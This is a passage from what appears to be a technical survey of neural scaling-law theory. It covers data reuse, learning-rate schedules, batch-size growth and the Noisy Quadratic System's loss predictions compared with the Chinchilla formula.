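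They therefore gave every optimiser AdamW's exponents and fitted only two factors for each, one multiplying the model size and the other the data. The size factor stayed between 0.95 and 1.02. The data factor for Muon was 2.1 in one family of models and 1.4 in another. For SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that follow the curvature, it was 2.6 and 1.8. SOAP's steps take longer, so its advantage in the first family was only a factor of 1.4 in running time.

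A law with shared exponents predicted the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones with less than half the error of separate laws. This suggests that any differences between the exponents are too small to measure over this range, though the shared law fitted the training points less closely than separate laws did. On a noiseless quadratic, by contrast, acceleration raises the exponent for training time by 1. Volkova and colleagues reconcile the two results by assuming an unknown transformation between the theoretical and measured losses. This transformation can absorb any difference in exponents, so the agreement is not evidence for the theory.

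Measurements at larger scale also conflict. Ramani and Jain cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which the speed-up of Muon and SOAP over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters, and another study in which it stayed near 1.4 when the hyperparameters were scaled carefully. Neither result suggests a better exponent, which would make the speed-up grow with scale.

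### Training on the same data again

In one pass, the number of examples D and the number of steps K are tied together by the batch size. With repeated data, K can grow while D stays fixed. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, worked out how far this helps, for a power-law regression on N random features with noisy labels and a batch size of one. If q ≥ p > 1, they proved that the reducible loss is of order

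$$N^{-(p-1)} + K^{-(p-1)/q} \qquad \text{as long as } K \lesssim D^{\,q/p}$$

up to logarithms. The number of distinct examples does not appear in the loss at all, so repeated examples are as good as fresh ones for up to about D^(q/p−1) passes.

Label noise sets this limit. After K steps, the model has learned about K^(1/q) modes. In each of them it also fits some of the noise in its D labels, which adds about 1/D to the loss. This added loss totals about K^(1/q)/D, and it equals the loss from unlearned modes when K is about D^(q/p). By then the model has learned about D^(1/p) modes, compared with D^(1/q) after a single pass.

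With a million examples, q = 2 and p = 1.5, and ignoring constants, repeating the data helps for about 100 passes. This raises the number of learned modes from 1,000 to 10,000 and lowers the loss from 0.032 to 0.010. If the model is large enough, the exponent for data improves from (p−1)/q = 0.25 to (p−1)/p = 0.33. Simulations with these values of q and p gave exponents close to both predictions.

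Repeating data does not change the compute exponents, since a repeated example takes as much compute as a new one. The best model size still grows as C^(1/(1+q)), but the run needs about C^(p/(1+q)) distinct examples instead of C^(q/(1+q)). In the example, a run of a billion operations needs about 32,000 distinct examples instead of a million.

If p is between q and q + 1, reusing data does not improve the data exponent, because one pass already learns as many modes as the noisy labels can determine. The refitted Chinchilla formula, with p ≈ 1.35 and q ≈ 0.95, falls in this range, although the theorem requires q above 1. If the result still holds there, repeating text would improve a language model's loss only by a constant factor or a logarithm.

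Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for a single pass to match several passes over the original. Both runs use their best constant learning rate. For a regression whose curvatures all stay above a fixed minimum, they proved that the reuse rate equals the number of passes at first and then levels off at a value proportional to log D. The logarithm comes from the constant learning rate, so a decaying learning rate may give a different result.

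They also solved a case without label noise, in which each example contains a single feature and feature frequencies follow a power law. Repeating data has limited benefit here because rare features never appear in the dataset. If frequencies fall as n^(−f) and curvatures as n^(−q), with q larger than f, the reuse rate levels off at about D^(q/f−1). For q = 4.5 and f = 3.5, the predicted exponent is 0.286, and simulations gave 0.279. A million examples would then be worth repeating about 50 times, ignoring constants.

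In the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for language models in 2023, the reuse rate depends only on the number of passes. Four passes over the same data count as 3.7 passes over fresh data, and additional passes can never raise the total above 16.4. Yan and colleagues tested whether dataset size also matters by training a model with 300 million parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens and comparing the results with a single pass over 200 billion tokens.

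Up to about five passes, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text. With a billion tokens, the reuse rate had dropped to three quarters of the number of passes by about 5.2 passes. This threshold rose with the logarithm of the dataset size D, so larger datasets tolerated more repetition. The five datasets span only a factor of ten in size, which is too little to tell a logarithm from a small power of D.

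## What do the models say about learning-rate schedules?

Most results so far assume a constant learning rate, but language models are usually trained with a rate that falls towards the end. Lowering the rate removes the noise floor in a single mode, and with many modes it can also change the exponents of the loss curve.

### Training time as a sum of learning rates

A small step with learning rate γ multiplies the error in a mode with curvature λ by about e^(−γλ). A whole run therefore multiplies it by e^(−λT), where T is the sum of all the learning rates. Without noise, the schedule affects the final loss only through this sum, so a thousand steps at 0.1 and ten thousand steps at 0.01 reach the same loss because both give T = 100. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, call the sum intrinsic time and use it to measure training time.

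With noise, it also matters when the rate is high. A step adds noise in proportion to γ²/B, and later steps remove it again if enough time is left. Their functional scaling law puts this into one formula, up to constant factors:

$$L \approx E + N^{-(p-1)} + T^{-\frac{p-1}{q}} + \int_0^T \frac{\sigma^2 + (1+t)^{-(p-1)/q}}{(1+T-t)^{\,2-1/q}}\;\frac{\gamma(t)}{B}\;dt$$

The second and third terms are the approximation error and the bias. The integral adds up the noise. The integrand's numerator is the strength of the gradient noise at time t, which comes from the labels (σ²) and the model's remaining error. The denominator describes how earlier noise is forgotten, and it grows with T − t, the time left in training. The power law in the denominator is the same as the kernel φ's in the random-features model.

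If the learning rate is constant and the labels are noisy, the integral is about γσ²/B, the noise floor. For q = 2, about 90% of it comes from the last 100 units of time, however long the run is. A schedule can therefore keep the rate high to speed up learning in the flat modes, then remove most of the noise by lowering the rate near the end.

### What decay gains

Li and colleagues compared three schedules on noisy data. Exponential decay lowers the rate by the same factor at every step. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), now common for language models, raises the rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. (The theory leaves out the warm-up.) With the best peak rate for each schedule, a large enough model and D examples, the reducible loss scales as follows:

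| Schedule | Easy tasks, p > q | Hard tasks, p < q |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | D^(−(p−1)/(p−1+q)) | D^(−(p−1)/(p−1+q)) |
| Exponential decay | (D/log D)^(−(p−1)/p) | (D/log D)^(−(p−1)/q) |
| WSD | D^(−(p−1)/p), times a smaller power of log D | D^(−(p−1)/q) |

On hard tasks, learning-rate decay restores the exponent that SGD would have without noise. On easy tasks, it gives an exponent of (p−1)/p, which no method can beat on noisy data of this kind. On an easy task with p = 2 and q = 1.5, decay raises the exponent from 0.40 to 0.50. Ignoring constant factors, a constant rate would need 32 million examples to match what a decaying rate achieves with one million.

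Exponential decay loses a logarithmic factor because it spends many steps at tiny learning rates. If the rate falls by a factor of K over K steps, a million-step run accumulates only about a fourteenth of the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, that it would if the initial rate were held constant. WSD avoids most of this loss because it holds the rate constant for most of the run.

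Decay also changes how the best model size N grows with compute C. With a tuned constant rate, N grows as C^(1/(p+q)). With decay, N grows as C^(1/(1+q)) on hard tasks, which matches the two-term law, and as C^(1/(1+p)) on easy ones.

### The best possible schedule

A follow-up from the same group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, looks for the schedule that gives the lowest final loss. Suppose first that the total time T is fixed. Halving the rate at some moment halves the noise from that stretch of time but doubles the number of steps needed to get through it. So the problem is to minimise

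$$\int_0^T \frac{\gamma(t)}{(1+T-t)^{2-1/q}}\,dt \qquad\text{while}\qquad \int_0^T \frac{dt}{\gamma(t)} = K$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality solves it in one line. The best rate is proportional to (1+T−t)^(1−1/(2q)), and as a function of the step number k this becomes

$$\gamma_k \propto \left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)^{2q-1}$$

The remaining noise is of order T^(1/q)/K. Balancing it against the bias gives T = K^(q/p), so the peak rate should scale as K^(q/p−1).

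For easy tasks, the best peak learning rate falls as runs get longer, and the rate should decline from the first step. With p = 2 and q = 1.5, the rate at step k of K is proportional to (1−k/K)², and the best peak halves when the run is 16 times longer. For hard tasks, the formula gives a peak that grows without limit as runs get longer, but training is unstable above a certain rate. The best schedule therefore stays at the highest stable rate and decays only over a final fraction of about K^(−(q−p)/(2q−1)) of the steps. For p = 1.5 and q = 2, a run of a million steps would decay the rate over roughly its last 10%. WSD schedules for language models typically use 10% to 20%.

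*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) independently derives the same two regimes. Bordelon and Mori also optimised the schedule numerically in a model with 500 features. At p = 3.5, this raised the loss exponent from 0.33 to 0.50 for q = 5, and from 0.56 to 0.71 for q = 2, as the theory predicts. Schedules in which the rate falls as a power of the step number did no better than a constant rate, even with the best power for each run length.

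The exact shape of the schedule matters much less than the results above suggest. Li and colleagues proved that if a schedule decays like (1−k/K)^m near the end, any m above q − 1 gives the best exponent once the peak rate is tuned. Linear decay has m = 1, so it achieves this for q below 2. Cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave down to zero, has m = 2 and achieves it for q below 3. At p = q = 5, cosine decay has an exponent of 0.71 instead of the best possible 0.80, and simulations averaged over 500 runs showed the slower rate.

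### Are language models easy or hard?

The functional scaling law has predicted loss curves well. Li and colleagues trained language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. They fitted the law to runs in which the learning rate drops in two steps, at 80% and 90% of training, and it then accurately predicted the curves for cosine and WSD schedules. Because they fitted the constants, this supports the law's form more than any particular values of p and q. They also fitted the law to another 1-billion-parameter model and used it to compute the best schedule. This schedule resembled WSD, but with a final rate far below the usual tenth of the peak rate, and it beat all three standard schedules.

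A WSD-like optimum indicates a hard task. But Bordelon and Mori found that GPT-2-style transformers behave like the easy case, because the best peak rate changed with the length of the run even when the rate decayed. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, p ≈ 1.35 and q ≈ 0.95, also point to an easy task, although the theory requires q above 1. The evidence for image classifiers is clearer. For residual networks on CIFAR-5M, the best peak rate stayed the same at different run lengths, as the theory predicts for a hard task, and earlier estimates of p ≈ 1.15 and q ≈ 2.0 for such a network also point to a hard task.

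Batch size could explain the conflict over language models, as Li and colleagues suggest. An easy task requires the ratio of learning rate to batch size, γ/B, to fall. If the batch is large enough, γ still reaches its stability limit, and the best schedule includes a plateau even though p is above q.

They also tested the effect of task difficulty directly, using a constant learning rate followed by linear decay. A ResNet-18 classifying the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 did best when the decay took up the last 40% of training after the warm-up. When it only had to distinguish animals from everything else in the same images, it did best when the decay began as soon as the warm-up ended. Each data point comes from only three runs.

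### Do the noise-limited phases survive?

Textbook learning theory says that a larger model fits more noise, yet the Chinchilla formula has no term that grows with model size. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, explain this with the decaying rate. They trained random-features regression on noisy labels, with a batch size of one and a rate that halves at regular intervals, about log D times in all. For p below q + 1, they proved that the reducible loss is of order

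$$N^{-(p-1)} + (\gamma D')^{-\frac{p-1}{q}} + \frac{\min\{N,\,(\gamma D')^{1/q}\}}{D'}, \qquad D' = \frac{D}{\log D}$$

where γ is the initial rate. The last term is the noise, which again comes to about 1/D for each learned mode.

Lin and colleagues describe this term as higher-order than the others, but by their formula it becomes negligible relative to the bias only if p is below q. For p = 1.5, q = 2 and γ = 1, it is about 3% of the bias when D' is a million. When p = q, the case in their main theorem, it is γ times the bias as long as the model is large enough, so it shrinks at the same rate and changes only the constant factor. When p is above q, it would come to dominate the bias unless γ falls as the dataset grows, and with the best γ it is again comparable to the bias. In all three cases, only two power laws show up in a curve fit. In simulations with p = q = 1.5, the fitted exponents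 were 0.54 for size and 0.34 for data, compared with the theory's predictions of 0.50 and 0.33.

None of this applies to the noise-limited phases of the random-features model. Phase III requires p above 2q, which the theorem does not cover, and Phase IV requires q below 1. The noise in these phases is also of a different kind, because the labels are exact.

The functional scaling law does cover p above 2q, at least for a model that trains its N steepest modes. Without label noise, the noise left at the end again comes mostly from the first steps, and it is of order

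$$\frac{\gamma(0)}{B}\; T^{-(2-1/q)}$$

which is the noise term of Phase III. Lowering the rate at the end cannot remove this noise, and it leaves less time to forget it. With q = 2, a linear decay over the whole run halves T and makes the remaining noise 2.8 times larger. A low rate in the first steps would reduce it, and a warm-up provides exactly that. So the formula suggests that Phase III survives decay but might not survive a long enough warm-up. For random features this remains unproved.

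When labels are noisy and p and q are both above 1, the theory predicts that the best model size under learning-rate decay grows more slowly than the square root of compute, so data should always grow faster than size. The data exponent also cannot exceed (p−1)/p. With the refitted size exponent of 0.35, that limit is 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.37. Language models therefore seem to learn from data faster than regression with noisy labels allows.

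### One loss curve for all model sizes

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured gradient noise. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict tokens of CIFAR-5M images and moves in chess games, and seven-layer networks on a synthetic regression task. They trained each model for its compute-optimal number of tokens.

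They then rescaled every loss curve, dividing the training progress by the length of the run and the reducible loss by its final value. The rescaled curves for all model sizes fell almost exactly on top of each other.

The Chinchilla formula shows why this should happen with a constant rate. At the compute-optimal point, the size term and the data term always have the same ratio. For a model that is a fraction x of the way through its run, the model size cancels, and the rescaled loss is

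$$\frac{a\,x^{-b} + b}{a+b}$$

where a and b are the exponents for size and data. If both are 0.35, a model of any size has 1.62 times its final reducible loss after a tenth of its run. If the training length grows too fast or too slowly with model size, the ratio drifts and the curves separate. In the chess experiments, the best number of tokens grew as N^1.02, and raising that exponent to 1.2 visibly broke the collapse.

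With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves differed from each other about as much as repeated runs of a single model with different random seeds. With a rate that decays to zero, they differed less than that, in some cases for the whole second half of training. This is possible because dividing by the final loss of the same run cancels the noise accumulated up to any given point. Only the noise added after that point remains, and a low learning rate adds little. A quadratic model predicts that the spread is proportional to √(γ(1−x̂)), where x̂ is the fraction of intrinsic time already used. The measured spread followed this prediction for many schedules.

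The same model predicts how a schedule bends the curve. If the rate changes slowly, noise in the steep modes settles almost at once to its floor for the current rate, and the loss at intrinsic time t is

$$L(t) \approx F(t) + \tfrac14\,\gamma(t)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma(t)$$

Here F is the loss without noise, which doesn't depend on the schedule, and Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise in a batch (after Adam's rescaling). Qiu and colleagues took the curve of a constant-rate run and corrected it for the difference in γ, using the noise measured under the new schedule. They replaced the ¼ with one fitted constant, 0.21, which reproduced the curves closely across schedules, model sizes and run lengths on CIFAR-5M. Their correction leaves out the change in Σ, which typically matters 3 to 10 times less than the change in γ as the rate decays. Oddly, including it sometimes made the fit worse.

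Surprisingly, for a given schedule, the amount of noise (the trace of Σ) divided by the reducible loss was nearly the same function of training progress for every model size. Label noise would make the trace follow the total loss, including the irreducible part. Gradient noise that shrinks along with the reducible loss looks more like the noise in regression with exact labels, where the limit of 0.26 would not apply. However, these models were small and did not train on text.

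### Schedules without a fixed end

All the best schedules above depend on K, so using them requires knowing in advance when training will stop. Li and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if the model is evaluated at its last parameters. A learning rate that follows a fixed, never-rising curve cannot give a better exponent than a constant rate, even if the curve's overall height is tuned for each run length.

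Averaging the parameters gets around this. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez and colleagues proved that for q < p ≤ 2q, averaged SGD reaches the best exponent, (p−1)/p, up to logarithms, with the rate

$$\gamma_k \propto k^{-(1-q/p)}$$

These rates add up to about k^(q/p) after k steps, which is the best intrinsic time for a run that ends at step k. The same schedule is therefore right for every stopping point. If p is at most q, a constant rate with averaging is enough.

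Besides the constant rate, their language-model experiments included a 1/√k schedule with averaging. The comparison with cosine decay was demanding because they tuned a separate cosine run for each training length. The 150-million-parameter model trained for up to 32 times the Chinchilla number of tokens, or about 106 billion, and the 300-million-parameter model for up to 16 times. They chose the settings for the constant and 1/√k schedules at 4 times the Chinchilla length and continued the runs unchanged. For the smaller model, the loss was never more than 0.0051 above the best cosine run with a constant rate, or 0.0041 with 1/√k. For the larger model, both schedules beat cosine at every length from 4 times Chinchilla onward.

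These runs provide little evidence about p and q, because schedules with exponents of 0 and ½ performed almost equally well. The two schedules also differed less than their exponents suggest, since the 1/√k rate starts to fall appreciably only after about 51,000 steps and was still a third of its peak at the end of the longest run. At a batch size of 4,096, the constant rate with averaging had generally outperformed cosine decay. The 1/√k schedule also outperformed cosine there but did worse than the constant rate, again as expected if decay only removes noise.

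### Growing the batch instead

The loss of SGD depends mainly on the ratio of the learning rate γ to the batch size B, so doubling the batch size should have the same effect as halving the learning rate, in half as many steps. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Seesaw* that, for linear regression with noisy labels and small learning rates, two runs have the same loss up to a constant factor if they change γ/B in the same way after the same numbers of examples.

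The learning rate γ and batch size B trade off differently under Adam because Adam divides the gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size falls as 1/√B, so the effective learning rate is proportional to γ√B. Seesaw therefore divides γ by √2 and doubles B wherever an ordinary schedule would halve γ, which keeps the effective rate constant. Keeping γ fixed and quadrupling B would give the same ratio of effective rate to batch size and need fewer training steps, but the effective rate would double each time, and training would eventually become unstable. In tests on a 150-million-parameter model, such aggressive schedules did worse.

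Replacing a full cosine decay in this way saves a fraction 1 − 2/π of the steps, or 36%. At the approximate critical batch size of each model, the final losses hardly changed:

| Parameters | Initial batch (sequences) | Cosine decay | Seesaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 256 | 3.0353 | 3.0346 |
| 300 million | 512 | 2.8696 | 2.8700 |
| 600 million | 1,024 | 2.7128 | 2.7132 |

The exchange fails for larger batches. With an initial batch of 1,024, the 150-million-parameter model reached 3.121 with cosine decay and 3.132 with Seesaw, and the gap widened with larger initial batches, up to 8,192. At these sizes, noise no longer dominates the gradient, so increasing the batch further changes little. An optimiser that normalises an almost exact gradient takes steps of fixed length, so it jumps back and forth across the minimum, and only a lower learning rate can stop that.

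For easy tasks, Bordelon and Mori found that growing the batch size during training makes the loss fall faster with the number of steps. If the schedule can adjust both γ and B on a fixed data budget, the loss falls with the number of steps K as K^(−(p−1)/q) instead of K^(−(p−1)/p). For p = 2 and q = 1.5, the exponent rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The exponent for data stays the same.

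## Can a noisy quadratic predict the loss of language models?

The theory so far mostly predicts exponents and leaves the constants undetermined, but someone planning a training run wants the loss itself. Li and Maddison turned the noisy quadratic into a formula, the Noisy Quadratic System (NQS), that predicts test loss from the model size N, the batch size B and the number of steps K. They fitted it to small language models and tested it on models trained with up to a thousand times more compute.

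### The formula

$$L(N,B,K) = E + \sum_{n>N}\frac{P}{n^{p}} + \sum_{n\le N}\frac{P}{n^{p}}\left(1-\frac{Q}{n^{q}}\right)^{2K} + \frac1B\sum_{n\le N}\frac{QR}{n^{q+r}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{Q}{n^{q}}\right)^{2(K-k)}$$

P and Q are now the initial loss and the curvature of the steepest mode, and R sets the strength of the noise. The learning rate does not appear, because the fit absorbs it into the other constants.

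In order, the terms are the irreducible loss, the approximation error in the modes the model never trains, the bias in the N modes it does train, and the variance. In the variance term, each step k adds noise to every trained mode, and the remaining K − k steps shrink that noise.

Because the bias sum stops at N, the formula avoids the two-term law's double counting. It also predicts that extra steps reduce the loss more for a larger model.

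Li and Maddison drop the random matrix from the random-features model and train the N steepest modes. This removes the distorted features and the error added by random mixing. If p is below q + 1, mixing changes only the constant in front of the approximation error, and fitting that constant can account for the change.

The noise has its own exponent, r. In the 2019 simulations of Zhang and colleagues, noise variance and curvature fell at the same rate, which would mean r = q. Once training has converged in mode n, the noise adds a loss of

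$$\frac{R}{B\,n^{r}\,(2-Q/n^{q})}$$

The noise is purely additive. Its contributions to the noise floor have a finite sum when r is above 1, so the floor hardly depends on model size, but it would keep growing with model size if r were 1 or less.

### The correction for LayerNorm

LayerNorm is a layer that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. Doubling the weights in front of it leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, and a given step also turns a larger weight vector less. The effective learning rate therefore falls with the squared length of the weight vector w. Li and Maddison take this rule from a 2017 paper by van Laarhoven, and periodically reset the learning rate of the quadratic to

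$$\gamma_k = \gamma_0\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|w_0\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|w_k\|^2}$$

The system predicts how the squared length grows, but the initial squared length, s, is an additional parameter. In the main experiment they set s to N × 0.02², because 0.02 is a common standard deviation for the initial weights of a language model. For other cases they recommend choosing s by a grid search on small-batch runs.

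The uncorrected formula predicted large-batch runs well but needed the correction for small batches. A calculation with the paper's fitted values suggests why. For a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 655 million tokens in 128-token sequences, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 128 gives four times as many steps. The uncorrected formula predicts that this lowers the reducible loss by about 12%. A real model should gain much less, because both batches are far below the critical size that measurements on language models would suggest. With the correction, the squared length of the weights roughly doubles over the small-batch run's 40,000 steps. This halves the learning rate, so the extra steps achieve less.

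### Fitting it

The NQS has seven parameters (E, P, p, Q, q, R and r) plus s, while the Chinchilla formula has five. To fit the parameters, Li and Maddison minimised the error in the logarithm of the loss over a set of finished training runs. They started from 1,000 initial guesses, improved each with 5,000 steps of Adam, and kept the best result.

This is only practical if the formula is fast to evaluate, and summing directly over a billion modes and many thousands of steps would be too slow. The sum over steps is a geometric series with a closed form. For the sum over modes, they add up the first 5% of the terms exactly, to a maximum of 100 terms, and replace the rest with an integral and a small correction. Evaluating the formula then takes the same time for any N and K, less than a second on their hardware, and a complete fit takes less than five minutes.

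Their fitting code could not compute gradients through the LayerNorm correction, so they fitted the seven main parameters without it and removed the runs that the correction would affect most. From the runs with varying batch sizes, they kept only those where halving the batch size and doubling the steps would lower the loss by at least 0.05. Noise hardly matters in these large-batch runs, so the noise parameters R and r are probably the least certain part of the fit.

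### The comparison with Chinchilla

The main experiment used models built like Pythia, a public family of language models, with up to 2 billion parameters. They were trained on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, with Adam and a cosine learning-rate schedule. Compute ranged over nine levels, each four times the last, from 9 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The fit used only the four lowest levels, up to 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

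At each level, models of different sizes trained at the critical batch size that Bergsma and colleagues recommend. Li and Maddison also fitted the NQS to runs with other batch sizes, for models of 10 million and 100 million parameters. They left these runs out when fitting the Chinchilla formula, which does not account for batch size. Including them raised the formula's error across model sizes from 9.0 to 11.8.

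The table gives the average error on runs left out of the fit, measured as the Huber loss of the log-loss in units of 10⁻⁵. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for larger ones. The compute gap is the largest held-out budget divided by the largest budget in the fit.

| Models and text | What varies | Compute gap | Chinchilla | NQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-style, OpenWebText2 | model size | 1,024 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
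| Pythia-style, OpenWebText2 | batch size | 16 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Pythia-style, OpenWebText2 | model size | 64 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-style, LM1B | model size | 6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-style, LM1B | batch size | 6 | 8.7 | 8.2 |

For errors of this size, the Huber loss is nearly proportional to the absolute error. In the first row, the NQS is off by about 2.6% of the loss on average and Chinchilla by about 9%. In the second, they are off by about 6% and 10%. The mean squared error gives large errors more weight than the Huber loss does, and it shows a wider gap in the batch-size test, with 3.5 × 10⁻³ for the NQS and 27.4 × 10⁻³ for Chinchilla.

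Chinchilla fits the training runs better, with an error of 0.8 against 2.8 for the NQS. Its error rises only to 1.1 when the training data include runs with other batch sizes. The NQS's advantage on held-out runs therefore can't come from using extra parameters to fit the training data more closely. The NQS's errors are about the same on held-out runs as on training runs, while Chinchilla's grow more than tenfold.

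The NQS's advantage over Chinchilla depends on how far the formulas extrapolate. Up to about 20 times the compute of the largest fitted run, the two are comparable. At 100 times, Chinchilla is clearly worse, while the NQS stays accurate up to about 4,000 times. Larger gaps leave only two compute levels to fit. Chinchilla's predictions also got worse when Li and Maddison fitted it to the lower-compute runs from Hoffmann's original study and predicted runs with 50 times the compute.

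The results for models in the style of Llama, Meta's family of language models, are much closer. LM1B has too few tokens for long runs, so the compute gap there is only six. Chinchilla also does well on the web pages at gaps that small, so these runs provide little evidence about long extrapolations. Even on batch size, which Chinchilla does not take into account, the NQS is only slightly better by the Huber measure, although its mean squared error is less than half as large (8.1 against 18.8).

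An average error of 2.6% is small for a thousandfold extrapolation but large for some practical decisions. For example, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by only about 1.3%. A formula can still rank configurations correctly if its errors at a given budget are all in the same direction, so Li and Maddison tested the ranking separately.

### Choosing N, B and K under two limits

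Compute is rarely the only limit on a training run. Li and Maddison combined a fixed compute budget with a limit on time, memory, or data. They approximate time as N × K, memory as B × N, and data as B × K times the sequence length. They evaluated the formula on a grid of configurations, discarded those that exceeded a limit, and chose the one with the lowest predicted loss.

Compute is proportional to N × B × K, so a run that uses its whole budget can reduce two of these quantities only by increasing the third. A time limit requires a larger batch, a memory limit requires more steps, and a data limit requires a larger model.

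The formula also shows how to adjust the remaining choices. Suppose the best unconstrained run has 50 million parameters, 20,000 steps and a batch of 512 sequences, and a deadline cuts the available time to a quarter. The batch must then grow to 2,048. With the fitted q and negligible noise, the best model shrinks to about 21 million parameters and trains for about 12,000 steps. It uses 2.4 times as much data as before, and its reducible loss is about 11% higher. Bergsma and colleagues similarly concluded from their critical-batch-size law that when both time and compute matter, a small model trained on a lot of data can be best, because its steps are faster and more data permits larger batches.

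In tests with each of the three limits, the configurations chosen with the NQS were close to the best ones found by actual training. The test budget was 2.36 × 10¹⁷ operations, only 1.6 times the largest run included in the fit for this experiment (1.47 × 10¹⁷). Nobody has yet shown that the NQS can be used to choose good configurations at a thousand times the compute of the largest fitted run.

### What the fitted values imply

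Li and Maddison report two fits for Pythia-style models on OpenWebText2:

| Parameter | Adam, cosine schedule | SGD, constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source exponent p | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Capacity exponent q | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Noise exponent r | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Irreducible loss E | 0.45 | 1.12 |

The Adam values correspond to α ≈ 0.30 and β ≈ 0.27 in the random-features model, and the SGD values to α = 0.35 and β = 0.22. Both points are in Phase Ib, the capacity-limited phase in the diagram by Paquette and colleagues. The low loss exponent of language models had already suggested this phase.

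The match with Phase Ib isn't exact, because Phase Ib requires the learning rate to fall as the model grows, while the uncorrected NQS uses the same rate for every size. At a fixed batch size, the best model size under the NQS therefore grows as C^(1/(1+q)), or C^0.63, instead of C^0.5. But the batch size in these experiments grew with the amount of data. If B grows as D^0.47, the number of steps grows only as D^0.53, and the best model size grows as about C^0.47. This is close to Chinchilla's equal scaling, even though q is far from 1.

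To see which terms matter, take a budget of 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, the Adam values, and a batch of 512 sequences. This table leaves out the LayerNorm correction and gives each term as a percentage of the lowest reducible loss:

| Model size N | Steps K | Approximation error | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 40,000 | 104.1 | 0.2 | 104.3 |
| 50 million | 20,000 | 95.8 | 4.2 | 100.0 |
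| 100 million | 10,000 | 88.2 | 16.5 | 104.7 |
| 200 million | 5,000 | 81.1 | 35.4 | 116.5 |

At the best size, about 96% of the reducible loss is approximation error, because the source exponent is so close to 1. A model ten times larger would still have 76% of that error.

Noise adds less than 1% in every row, and about half of that comes from the steepest mode. It matters only at small batches, adding about 7% at 32 sequences. So for most runs the noisy quadratic behaves almost like a noiseless one, and batch size matters mainly because it determines how many steps a given amount of data allows.

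With the same 655 million tokens, the uncorrected formula predicts that the best batch size is roughly 200 sequences for a model with 10 million parameters and less than 100 for one with 100 million, since the larger model has more modes to learn and needs more steps. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that, with the learning rate and the amount of data held fixed, the best batch size instead grew with model size. Bergsma and colleagues found that it does not depend on model size. The LayerNorm correction could change the prediction, and the measurements disagree with each other, so this is not yet a clear failure.

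### How demanding was the test?

The largest run used 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-thousandth of what it took to train Chinchilla in 2022. With that much compute, a model with 2 billion parameters can be trained on only about 5 billion tokens. *Fast Catch-up, Late Switching* (Wang et al., 2026) used larger runs, of up to a trillion tokens, to test a quadratic theory's predictions about changing the batch size during training.

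The text was also simplified, with a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens (GPT-2 has about 50,000) and sequences of only 128 tokens. With so little context, a model cannot use connections across a long document, so the fitted exponents may not carry over to ordinary language models. The batch-size test covered only two model sizes, both of which had been included in the fit.

All the Pythia-style runs with Adam started from a learning rate of 0.001. The Chinchilla formula is meant for well-tuned runs, and the best learning rate often changes with model size. Part of the formula's error could therefore come from large models trained at a poor learning rate. A comparison with tuned learning rates would show whether this is the case.

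The learning rate is also the NQS's weakest point. In early experiments, Li and Maddison found that changing the rate affected the predicted loss more than the loss of real language models. Halving the rate in the uncorrected formula acts like halving the number of steps, which raises the reducible loss by about 12% for the 100-million-parameter model in the table. Li and Maddison leave open whether the NQS can predict how the best learning rate changes with batch size, model size or training length.

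A rival formula, from *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, avoids the problem by assuming that the learning rate is always tuned. It adds separate power laws in model size, batch size and steps to an irreducible loss, and also has seven parameters. Fitting it required the best learning rate for each of 246 configurations, found from about 3,000 runs. The formula predicted the best batch size well, even with only two batch sizes per configuration, but predicted the loss less accurately at the smallest and largest amounts of data. Its compute-optimal model size was also very different from that of a Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs, so the paper does not consider it reliable for predicting that size.

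### Does good prediction confirm the mechanism?

The two seven-parameter formulas come from different training runs but have similar exponents for model size and steps. These are 0.12 and about 0.20 in the NQS, and 0.13 and about 0.18 in the three-term law. The noise terms differ more. With batch size B, noise falls as 1/B in the NQS but only as about B^(−0.14) in the three-term law. Tuning the learning rate for every batch size may explain some of that difference.

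The NQS and the three-term law also both give an implausible irreducible loss. On the same text, the NQS estimates it at 0.45 for Adam and 1.12 for SGD, although it should be a property of the text and not depend on the optimiser. The three-term law puts it at practically zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable, while the Chinchilla formula gives 1.26 for the same runs. A low irreducible loss with a small size exponent can fit nearly the same data as a higher one with a larger exponent, so accurate predictions do not determine the irreducible loss or the exponent.

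The fitted quadratic also fails at the start of training. Before the first step, its terms add up to a loss of at least 15, but guessing uniformly among 3,000 tokens gives only 8.0. The fit used only the final losses of runs, so it didn't constrain the early part of the curve.

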